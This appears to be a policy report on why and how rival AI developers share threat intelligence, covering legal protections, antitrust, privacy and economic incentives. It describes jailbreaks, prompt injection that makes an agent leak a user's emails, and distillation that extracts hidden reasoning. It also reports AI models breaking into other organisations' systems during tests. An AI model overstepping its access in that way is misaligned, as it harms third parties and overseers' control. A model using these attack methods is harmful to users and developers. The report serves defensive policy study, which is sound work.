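Companies that close an attacker's accounts one after another give the attacker time to move. If Anthropic bans a reseller on Monday and Google does so on Thursday, the reseller can shift its customers to Google for three days while it sets up somewhere else. Closing all the accounts at once would be more disruptive, but the first company to find the reseller would have to let it keep extracting data or helping criminals until the others were ready. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may also worry about antitrust law.

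Disruption works better when it targets something that attackers find hard to replace. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators. Anthropic has found distillers' accounts that share payment methods, so a payment company might do more harm to a reseller than another AI developer could.

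#### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft has tried to punish people who misuse its AI services. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others, who made harmful images with it. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it believed were responsible, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

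Microsoft said that after the lawsuit, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Such mistrust can break up a criminal group, since its members depend on people they have never met. But Microsoft gave no count of stolen credentials or harmful images before and after the lawsuit. An American judgment may also do little to deter defendants in countries that won't enforce it.

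The lawsuit also depended on Microsoft's evidence about its own service. Intelligence from several companies might help identify such a group sooner, or help show greater damage in court.

### Whether attackers have somewhere else to go

The table applies the argument's four steps to three kinds of attacker. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and individual groups will differ.

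| Step | Criminals | State agencies | Commercial rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reveals more attacks | Likely, if they reuse accounts or tools | Less likely, because they can afford separate ones for each target | Likely, because they target several developers |
| Detection is costly | Sometimes; police can arrest them in some countries | Rarely | Some delay, but accounts are cheap |
| Attackers notice | Often, if someone tells them | Yes | Yes |
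| They lack a substitute | Seldom | Sometimes | Only if every leading developer blocks them |

The last step is the weakest, especially for criminals, because anyone can download a capable AI model and run it on their own or rented computers. The developer can't read the prompts or close an account. A criminal who loses access to ChatGPT can use such a model to write phishing emails, and sharing intelligence between OpenAI and Google won't prevent that.

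Criminals who switched from the best hosted models to downloadable ones would lose some capability, and they would need money and some skill to run a large model. How much this matters depends on the task. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That could be partly because Anthropic had restricted access to the Mythos models or because some of these models were new. But it also suggests that many attackers can manage with a less capable model, in which case a downloadable one would serve them nearly as well.

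State agencies can do without a particular provider more easily than most criminals can, since they can pay for the computers and staff to adapt a downloaded model. Yet some have kept using American services despite repeated, publicly announced account closures. They may find hosted models better or more convenient, and the closures apparently haven't caused enough inconvenience to make them stop.

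#### Rivals and the provider next door

Commercial rivals have fewer alternatives because they want the outputs of the best models. The three agencies list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, among the models Moonshot distilled, but most of the others were available only through their developers' services or approved partners. A distiller's main substitute for one leading American model is therefore another leading American model.

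Sharing therefore has a better chance of deterring distillation than other attacks, provided all the leading developers take part, including xAI, which is outside the Forum. Cloud platforms and resellers would also have to take part, as the agencies advise, because a distiller needs only one platform or reseller that doesn't check its customers closely.

Sharing information about flaws may deter distillers more than sharing lists of accounts. Based on OpenAI's internal tests, a distiller trying to extract hidden reasoning would need about two attempts per success against GPT-6 Astra and about 500 against its successor. No plausible rate of account closures would make distillation that much harder. But if other developers have the same flaw and don't fix it, the distiller can get similar material from them as easily as before. A warning that leads all of them to fix it would remove those alternatives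 too.

Distillation can also help other attackers. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, and that releasing them openly would spread their capabilities beyond any government's control. When a developer releases a successful copy for download, criminals get a better substitute for the hosted models they have been banned from using.

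## Which laws protect or discourage sharing?

US law protects companies well when they exchange ordinary technical information about cyberattacks. The protection is less certain for information about jailbreaks and distillation, and it barely covers findings about what a model can do. Most of this protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has lapsed twice since September 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Other laws can discourage sharing. Antitrust law limits what rivals may tell one another, and privacy law limits what they may pass on about their users. The risk of an investigation can also discourage a company from describing its own failures.

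### What the 2015 Act covers

Suppose OpenAI wants to tell Google about an internet address attackers are using. OpenAI's lawyers may worry that an innocent user of the address will sue, or that the message will look like collusion. If OpenAI also tells the government, a journalist might obtain the message through a public records request, or a regulator might use it against the company. Congress wrote the 2015 Act to ease these worries for two kinds of information.

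The first kind is a "cyber threat indicator", which under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) means information needed to describe or identify such things as a vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, probing for weaknesses, unauthorised remote control of a computer, or the harm an incident caused. The legal term is broader than "indicator" as used above because it includes flaws as well as traces of an attack.

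The second kind is a "defensive measure", which is anything applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A filter rule is one example. Congress excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems, so the Act doesn't give companies permission to hack their attackers.

The table summarises the main protections.

| Concern | Protection | Main limit |
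|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss suits against private companies over sharing or receiving the information | The company must have followed the Act's rules |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange the information for cybersecurity purposes | No cover for exchanging prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Public release | Federal, state and local governments must refuse public records requests for it | Courts may still require disclosure in criminal cases |
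| Regulation | Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities | It may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Trade secrets | Giving it to the federal government doesn't waive legal protection | The government may still use it for purposes listed in the Act |

The Act also lets a company share "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides many privacy rules, but the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code requires recipients to obey the sender's lawful restrictions on the information. This supports arrangements like the Frontier Model Forum's list of nine permitted uses, at least for material the Act covers.

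#### Gaps in the protection

A company's protection from lawsuits depends on the route it uses to send threat indicators to the government. The U.S. Code makes the Department of Homeland Security's system the standard route for indicators sent electronically, with exceptions for follow-up messages and for reports to a company's own regulator. An AI developer that emails an indicator only to CAISI, through their voluntary channel, may therefore not be protected from a lawsuit over the email.

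The U.S. Code also excludes foreign powers, including foreign governments, from the organisations with which companies may share under the Act. Anthropic could warn a private French developer under the Act, but not the British government's AI Security Institute. Warning the Institute could still be lawful, but Anthropic couldn't rely on the Act to defend it.

The Act also puts no pressure on the recipient to patch. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) states that the Act creates no duty to share information, and no duty to warn others or act after receiving it. A company that accepts a rival's warning therefore takes on no new legal obligation under the Act. This probably makes companies more willing to listen, but it also lets them ignore the warning.

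### Testing the definitions on AI

Congress wrote the definitions with attacks on computer systems in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. The table applies the definitions to four kinds of information, two of which must be divided further. Its entries are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

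| Information | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Address used to control hijacked computers | Yes | The definition lists this |
| Jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak private data | Probably | The safeguard protects confidential information |
| Jailbreak that produces advice on weapons | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people, not a computer system |
| Pattern of accounts extracting hidden reasoning | Probably | The attackers defeat a technical protection |
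| Pattern of accounts copying ordinary answers | Doubtful | The provider gives these answers to its users |
| Finding that a model could help make a biological weapon | Probably not | Nobody is attacking a computer system |

#### Addresses and jailbreaks

Legal protection for sharing clearly covers an address used in a cyberattack, but it may not cover one from which someone asked a chatbot to write propaganda, because the propaganda doesn't threaten any computer system.

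The Act protects information about defeating a "security control", which the U.S. Code defines as a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. The safeguard that a jailbreak defeats may not meet this definition. The Act probably does apply if hidden instructions in a web page make an AI agent send a user's emails to a stranger, because the broken safeguard was protecting confidentiality.

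A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent has a different purpose. The text gives some support to the argument that any jailbreak damages a system's integrity by making it do something its owner has forbidden, but on that reading almost every breach of a content rule would count as a cyberattack. A jailbreak that produces malicious software falls in between, because the safeguard protects computers, but mostly those belonging to other people.

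The same jailbreak often works for many harmful requests. A developer that demonstrated one by making an AI agent reveal private data, rather than by asking about nerve agents, would have a better claim to legal protection and would give the recipient much the same technical information.

#### Distillation accounts

The main obstacle to sharing intelligence about distillation is that the legal definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Copying a model through a paid chatbot account obtained honestly may fall under this exclusion.

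The words "solely" and "consumer" both limit the exclusion. Distillers often use false identities, which goes beyond breaking the terms, and many reach models through a business interface with commercial terms. Even when the exclusion doesn't apply, a company relying on the Act must show an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information. This is harder to show when the distiller only collects answers the provider meant to give.

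The July campaign against OpenAI is a stronger case. The users wanted reasoning that OpenAI had deliberately hidden, and they got around the encryption protecting it. An account pattern that identifies such users would probably qualify. The answer varies a lot between campaigns, which helps explain why the Forum's executive director told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

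#### Dangerous capabilities

A finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon probably falls outside the Act, because it describes the model's abilities rather than an attack on a computer system or a flaw in a security control. If testers needed a jailbreak to get the dangerous answers, the Act might cover the jailbreak but not what it revealed.

The Act lets the government use an indicator it has received to respond to a specific threat of death, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. This provision does not broaden the definition of an indicator.

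The Act fits threats best and capabilities of concern worst among the three kinds of information that the Forum's members share, so their agreement must rely on other legal grounds for some of its most serious information. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers want broader definitions, and Congress could add AI to those definitions. But a broader definition would also let companies share more information about their users without fear of lawsuits, and privacy was already a main concern when Congress debated the original law.

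### Two lapses and a series of short renewals

The 2015 Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Fifty-two industry organisations urged Congress in May 2025 to renew it before then, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Congress missed the deadline and has since temporarily extended the Act through spending bills.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 | The Act takes effect |
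| 30 September 2025 | First lapse |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends the Act to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Second lapse, which lasts until early February |
| Early February 2026 | Congress extends the Act to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extends the Act to 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | House members introduce a bill that would extend it again |

DiMolfetta (2026) reported the September extension in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a bill introduced that day would fund the government until 19 March 2027. The House had not yet passed it.

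Few people in the dispute object to sharing itself. The main obstacle to renewing the law has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul has accused CISA of helping to suppress lawful speech online, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he insists any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

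In November, business groups asked Congress to put a 10-year renewal into the annual defence bill, which lawmakers treat as must-pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among those asking for protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Paul will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may remove the main obstacle. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is expected to lead the committee.

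#### What happens to sharing during a lapse

Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, written during the first gap, advised that companies could still share after the Act lapsed, but with more legal risk. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) listed the lost protections, including those against lawsuits, antitrust claims, public release and regulatory use.

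A separate clause of the U.S. Code still protects information that companies shared before a lapse. A company that sent Google an indicator on 29 September 2025 could still rely on the Act in a lawsuit brought that October, but a company that waited until 1 October could do so only if Congress later made the renewal retroactive. A cautious lawyer might therefore hold back a message until Congress acts, which would lengthen the sharing delay.

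The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act, companies may be less willing to share with one another and with the government, and suggested that the market for some cybersecurity services could collapse. It did not measure either effect, and no one appears to have published figures for how much companies shared during the two gaps.

The first gap lasted 43 days, long enough to compare with the weeks before and after. But it coincided with a government shutdown, and the same bill ended both. A fall in the indicators flowing through CISA could therefore reflect absent government staff as much as lawyers' concerns about sharing. Exchanges among companies would be a better test because they don't depend on government employees. The Forum could count its members' warnings for those weeks without revealing their contents.

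Some evidence suggests that the Act affects sharing less than its supporters believe. Microsoft and Google published their reports on SesameOp and PROMPTFLUX during the first gap, though a public report carries different risks from a private warning. Sharing through CISA's automated programme also collapsed between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection clearly wasn't enough to keep people sharing. Some companies may still need that protection, especially those with cautious lawyers and little to gain from taking part.

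*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also relies mainly on expert opinion. GAO staff reviewed documents, interviewed specialists and held a meeting of experts over several days. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key problems for defenders who use AI. GAO listed 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more consistent cybersecurity requirements. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that GAO's experts wanted a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act, but criticises GAO for not mentioning the lapses. The GAO study doesn't show how much the law contributes to the insufficient sharing that experts described.

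### What rivals may tell each other

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, but it becomes risky when it helps rivals coordinate prices, output or product plans.

In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, and the fingerprint of a malicious file doesn't help a company predict a rival's prices. But the statement only described how the agencies intended to enforce the law, so it couldn't prevent a private lawsuit. Congress's exemption in the 2015 Act gives companies firmer protection, including against state antitrust law that is consistent with the federal rules.

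The agencies have since withdrawn other guidance that companies relied on. In 2023 they withdrew health care policy statements that included a "safety zone" for certain information exchanges, which companies in other industries had also followed. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Neither withdrawal included the 2014 statement, so AI companies can still cite it when they share technical threat information, along with the Act's exemption while the Act is in force. For other information, they have to judge from past court decisions whether an exchange is likely to harm competition.

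#### Technical warnings that reveal business plans

According to the U.S. Code, the Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A warning about an AI model can easily touch on these subjects.

| Part of a warning | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt pattern that extracts hidden reasoning | Low | It is technical and helps the recipient defend itself |
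| The date of the next model release, which will contain the fix | High | It reveals a product plan |
| The names of large resellers that look suspicious | Moderate | It may reveal important customers |
| A planned price rise to cover losses from fraud | High | It could help rivals coordinate prices |

AI companies are likely to find release dates awkward to share. In OpenAI's internal tests, the large improvement against extraction of hidden reasoning came with a new model version. A rival with the same flaw would benefit from knowing how OpenAI fixed it, but telling the rival when the fix would be ready could reveal when the next model was due. OpenAI could describe the fix without giving the date, and the rival would lose little because it has to repair its own model anyway.

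Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from business plans. If a developer reports that its unreleased model has become much better at planning biology experiments, it also tells its rivals something about a future product. It could wait until after the release, but that would delay the warning. It could also share the safety test without its own results, so that rivals could check their models without learning how the unreleased one performs.

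The mention of boycotts matters for coordinated bans. If several developers agree to refuse the same reseller, the reseller could claim that they had organised a boycott. The companies can lower that risk by sharing the evidence and deciding separately whether to close the accounts. Members of Lantern, the programme against child sexual exploitation, already have to investigate each signal themselves before acting. But separate decisions take different amounts of time, which gives a reseller the chance to move its customers.

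Companies can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance how it would view a specific plan. The department gave one to an electricity research group in 2000 for a cybersecurity information exchange, and the 2014 statement drew on it. A letter covering information about jailbreaks, capabilities and accounts used for distillation could give AI developers much of the clarity they have asked Congress for without a new law, though it would not bind the courts.

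#### The EU rule

EU competition law applies to conduct that affects competition in the EU, even if the companies are American. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, one company's disclosure of commercially sensitive information can amount to a concerted practice if a rival receives it and stays in the market, even if the rival shares nothing in return.

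Sharing technical threat information is usually unproblematic under EU competition law, for the same reason as in the US. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to ensure that organisations can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and near-misses, but it doesn't exempt those exchanges from competition law. An exchange that restricts competition is lawful only if it meets four conditions, including that it benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary.

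A group such as the Forum therefore can't rely on the 2015 Act for its members' business in Europe. But it can use much the same precautions there as in the United States, such as having lawyers define the permitted topics and keeping sales staff away from the shared material.

### Information about users

An AI company's evidence of an attack often consists of text its users wrote. A prompt can contain a jailbreak alongside the user's medical history or an employer's source code. Account records may identify an innocent person whose credentials were stolen.

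The main US law here is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. One part of it generally forbids providers of communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages, with exceptions such as when users consent or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. The rules for account records are looser, and a provider may generally share those records more freely with another company than with the government. It isn't clear how far the law applies to conversations with a chatbot, which gives AI companies a reason to be cautious about sharing them.

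While the 2015 Act is in force, it overrides these restrictions for the information it covers. The law firm Wiley's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* warned that a lapse would expose companies to claims under federal and state privacy laws. It added that plaintiffs already use wiretapping laws to bring class actions over common online practices. This makes lawsuits plausible, but the article doesn't cite any that resulted from a lapse.

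The Act doesn't override contracts. If an AI developer has promised a bank not to share the bank's prompts, the Act doesn't release the developer from that promise. Business customers often negotiate such terms, so some of the most valuable evidence may be in accounts whose contents the developer has agreed to keep confidential.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by sharing less. To block a jailbreak, a rival usually needs to know the technique, not the conversation it appeared in. A developer could have a language model write variants of the jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did to train their filters. The developer could then check the variants for personal details and share them instead of the original prompt. Sharing less would be harder for distillation, because defenders identify those campaigns by comparing accounts, addresses and payment methods.

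Earlier sharing schemes have a fairly reassuring privacy record. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the 2015 Act. But those reviews mostly concerned technical indicators, many of them supplied by government agencies. Chatbot conversations contain far more personal information than a list of malicious websites.

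EU data protection law is stricter than US law about some of the basic data in threat warnings. An internet address can count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation treats network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate, and companies must also follow its rules on sending personal data out of Europe. A developer with European users may need to remove more from a warning than US law requires, or prepare two versions.

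### Confidential talks with the government

Threat information often comes up in meetings, where people discuss much more than individual indicators. An AI company might want to tell officials which of its safeguards are weakest or ask how other companies have responded to an attack. Much of that conversation would fall outside the 2015 Act.

For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council also protected such talks. US law normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings and publish their records, but the Department of Homeland Security exempted the council so that companies and officials could discuss weaknesses in private. The department ended the council in March 2025, about six months before the Act first lapsed, so companies had neither protection during that 43-day lapse.

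The council's successor is ANCHOR-CI. Its value to AI developers depends on whether its meetings have the same exemption and whether the developers can take part. The old council was organised around critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not a sector of its own. Large developers may be able to join through the information technology sector, alongside many companies that don't build frontier models.

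Neither body would make much difference to a warning sent from one AI company to another, since no official needs to take part. Confidential talks matter more when the government has something to contribute, such as the identity of a foreign attacker. They may also help when officials and many companies have to plan a response to a finding before anyone can publish the details, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI took to the US government.

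### When a disclosure reaches a regulator

Inquiries into AI incidents in 2026 show why a company might hesitate to disclose its own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

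The disclosures may not have caused the inquiries. Hugging Face had announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so regulators would have had a reason to ask questions anyway. The Federal Trade Commission also said it had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Even so, a lawyer at a company that has just found a similar incident can see that the two developers that gave the most detailed public accounts of their incidents now face a US inquiry and may soon face formal EU investigations.

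The 2015 Act wouldn't have prevented this. It limits how regulators can use indicators and defensive measures that a company gives to the government under the Act, but a blog post is public and isn't limited to those things. The limit also protects only "lawful activities", and investigators would want to know whether the company had broken the law. It doesn't bind European regulators.

Warning a rival privately also carries legal risk. The limit on regulatory use applies to information given to governments, so it doesn't clearly stop a regulator from demanding messages that two companies exchanged. If a company tells a rival that its test network was open to the internet for three months, the warning could help the rival close the same gap that afternoon, but it could also become evidence against the sender. A lawyer might cut that admission and leave only advice to check the network, which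 the recipient could easily treat as routine.

#### The case for accountability

People who want more disclosure can reply that regulators should investigate when a company's product breaks into someone else's computers. The affected organisations have a claim to know what happened, and customers need to judge whether the product is safe. If investigators couldn't use information that a company had shared with rivals or officials, a careless company could protect itself by reporting everything quickly.

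Outside scrutiny can also improve the shared information. Anthropic was preparing records for an outside evaluator when it found the incident that its first search had missed. Other developers then learned of a case that was not in the July report.

Congress accepted part of this argument in 2015. A regulator can't take an indicator that a company volunteered under the Act and use it to regulate that company's lawful activities. But the Act leaves in place whistleblower protections and other federal laws that require companies to report. A regulator that learns of an incident from a victim, an employee or a mandatory report can still investigate it.

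The same division could work for AI incidents if Congress extended it to them. A company would send other developers the technical facts they need to protect themselves, such as how a model reached the internet, and regulators would agree not to use that message as evidence. The company would still face the ordinary legal process for the incident. Companies would remain somewhat reluctant to share, because a warning could alert a regulator to an incident that the regulator could then try to prove from other evidence.

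## Why might rival AI companies hold information back?

Even with full legal protection, a company may prefer not to warn a rival. The rival gets most of the benefit, while the company that warns it does the work and may reveal its own weakness. Economic models mostly predict that rivals will share too little unless something rewards them for sharing. AI companies have the most reason to cooperate on distillation and catastrophic risks, where their interests overlap most.

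### A game for two companies

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats sharing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by withholding information, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both shared than if neither did. A company gains *G* from its rival's information and loses *L* by sharing its own. The table uses *G* = 10 and *L* = 4.

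| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 10 |
| A withholds | A gets 10, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 10 by withholding and only 6 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 4 by sharing. A therefore withholds in either case, and so does B. Each ends up with 0, though each would have had 6 if both had shared.

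#### Dealing with the same rival again

Companies that expect to exchange information repeatedly can punish each other for withholding. Suppose A and B exchange information every month, and each values a gain next month at *δ* times the same gain today. If A withholds and B then stops sharing for good, A gains 10 once and nothing afterwards. A does at least as well by continuing to share if *δ* is at least *L*/*G*, which is 0.4 here. For most companies, *δ* is far higher than 0.4.

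Sharing is harder to sustain if B is slow to notice that A is withholding information. When A can withhold for *k* months before B finds out, sharing is stable only if *δ*^*k* is at least *L*/*G*. With a one-year delay, *δ* must be at least about 0.93, so A must value next month's gain almost as much as today's.

AI companies may find withholding hard to detect, because a rival that sends no warnings may have found nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu model companies that sometimes miss withholding and sometimes suspect an honest partner. They prove that such companies, if patient enough, can still sustain nearly full sharing if an outside monitor publishes ratings of them or if they can tell one another whom they suspect. But the proof shows only that sharing can last. A group in which nobody shares is also stable, and a false suspicion can interrupt sharing among honest members.

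#### Making access depend on contribution

An intermediary could wait until B has contributed before giving it A's information. A company that withholds would then get 0 instead of 10, so each prefers to share if it expects the other to share. Both could still withhold if each expects the other to.

Existing sharing centres often don't apply such a rule. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, some ISAC members take more than they contribute but keep all the benefits of membership.

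### Does sharing replace security spending?

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. A company's chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as it receives more of the other company's security work. They assume that a breach costs the victim a fixed amount and doesn't affect the other company's profits. They also assume that information from the other company never makes a company's own spending more productive.

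If an outside body enforces sharing, each company spends the same or less on security, and its total cost from breaches and security spending falls. Security may improve, worsen or stay the same. Suppose each company would spend $10 million without sharing, and with sharing, each dollar its partner spends protects it exactly as much as 50 cents of its own. Each then spends about $6.7 million and is as secure as before. In one of the paper's examples, spending falls by about 8% and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%.

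In the model, neither company shares anything if both can choose how much to share, even though sharing has no direct cost. The more A shares, the more B cuts its own spending, which leaves B with less to share with A. An AI developer could likewise employ fewer people to look for jailbreaks once it can rely on its rivals' reports. Warnings would then travel faster, but companies would discover fewer flaws.

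#### When customers reward sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two companies with competing products first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing information lowers the recipient's security costs and makes customers more confident in the recipient's product, but the company that shares it risks a leak that would drive customers away.

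Sharing and spending reinforce each other if the gain in customer confidence is large enough and one company's security spending doesn't take too many customers from the other. More of either by one company then leads the other to do more of both. Under these conditions:

- Companies share more when their products are close substitutes, because sharing softens price competition.
- Larger companies share and invest more, because they have more sales to gain from.
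- Companies still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and less again than would be best for society.

If sharing threat intelligence reduces demand for the recipient's product, neither rival shares it. Companies also have less incentive to share information that lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices.

Leading chatbots are fairly close substitutes, which by this model should encourage sharing. But a company may get most of the reputational benefit by joining the Frontier Model Forum, even if it shares little, because customers can see that Anthropic and Google are both members but can't see a confidential warning from one to the other.

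Developers run security filters on every conversation, so telling a rival how to build a cheaper filter would lower the rival's cost of serving each customer. This discourages companies from sharing filter designs, though Anthropic has published its design for a cheaper one.

#### What later tests found

In *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry*, Yang, Kwon and Lee (2020) indirectly tested how sharing affects security spending by comparing US cybersecurity companies with companies in other industries before and after the 2015 Act. The security companies' market value rose relative to the cost of their assets, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that customers were spending more on security. Large security companies benefited most. The result fits Gal-Or and Ghose's argument better than that of Gordon and colleagues, but investors may have valued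 these companies more for other reasons, and the study didn't measure how much anyone shared.

Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, tested whether sharing among 262 members of an ISAC was related to their attitudes, their trust in others, the effort involved, and what they expected in return. They found significant associations between such factors and sharing, though these can't show which caused which. The study suggests that sharing depends on individual analysts as well as on company strategy. An analyst who has to fill in a long form may not bother, even if the chief executive supports sharing.

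The clearest measurement of the harm from withholding information comes from companies that banks hire to remove fake websites. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton obtained lists of such sites from rival companies that didn't share them with each other. Their results appear in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge University security blog. A fake site stayed up about five days longer if the company responsible for removing it never learned of it, and two days longer if that company learned of it after a rival did. They estimated that the lack of sharing between two companies put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The sites that a company missed may have been harder to remove, so sharing might not have saved all of that time.

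Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, one of the companies in this market, objected in a comment on the post. He argued that forced sharing would make the best companies give away what they had paid to find, and that these companies would then leave the business. Gordon and colleagues predicted this free-riding, but antivirus companies have shared malware samples since the early 1990s without leaving their industry.

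### What an AI company could lose by sharing

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear "competitive disadvantage", penalties or legal liability. No public document shows an AI company withholding a warning for commercial reasons, but several motives are plausible.

A company may not want customers or investors to know how often its safeguards fail. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies that found companies' share prices fell after they announced security breaches. A private warning to a rival is less damaging than a public announcement, but the rival's sales staff might hear of it, and bank or government customers might then ask the company whether it is true.

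A detailed report can also reveal how a model works. If a jailbreak succeeds only when a model reasons for a long time, a rival may learn something about how the developer trained the model. A report on a dangerous capability gives clues about the developer's next model and, under some safety policies, might lead the recipient to relax. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure their models' risks relative to competitors' models. Under such a policy, a company may treat a danger in its own model as less serious if another company's model already poses it.

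Security is also a selling point. OpenAI can advertise that, in internal tests, attempts to extract its newest model's hidden reasoning almost never succeed. That claim would attract fewer customers if OpenAI had helped every competitor reach the same level.

The company with the best safeguards may have the least to gain from sharing, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition on AI agents suggested. Suppose the leading company gains only 2 from a rival's information and loses 4 by sharing its own. It is worse off even if the rival always reciprocates, so the prospect of future exchanges gives it no reason to share. Gal-Or and Ghose similarly suggest that the company better able to use shared information may be less willing to provide any.

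#### When a rival's failure is bad for business

A serious incident at one AI company could hurt all of them. Customers might delay buying any AI product, and governments might restrict the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, extended to people at other AI companies.

A company can have a reason to warn a rival that never warns it in return, because an incident at the rival could harm the company too. Suppose a warning costs company A 4 units and reduces the chance of a serious incident at company B by five percentage points. Sending it is worthwhile if the incident would cost A more than 80 units. But if the incident would mainly lead B's customers to switch to A, A has another reason to stay silent.

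The shared harm is probably greatest for disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to design. It is also substantial for distillation, because a Chinese developer that copies GPT can then compete with Claude as well. The common interest is much weaker for an ordinary jailbreak that embarrasses one company.

#### What companies promise in writing

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 and scored how firmly each company committed to sharing information with peers and governments.

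| Company | Score for information sharing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% |
| G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates | 90% |
| Amazon | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Anthropic's framework named the Forum as a recipient of findings about dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities. Amazon promised in its framework to share threat patterns and countermeasures through the Forum. OpenAI's framework mentioned working with industry and government but didn't specify what the company would share. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025 by replacing "would" with "may" in several places, which lowered its score.

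These scores measure what companies have promised to do. OpenAI had signed the same sharing agreement as Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and later told the Forum about the July distillation campaign. The differences in scores show that companies want different amounts of freedom to decide case by case whether to share, as a company would if it expected some warnings to hurt it.

A company may still encourage rivals to share information by committing to share its own first. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies share more when one commits first and the other responds than when both decide at once.

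### Leaks and the size of the group

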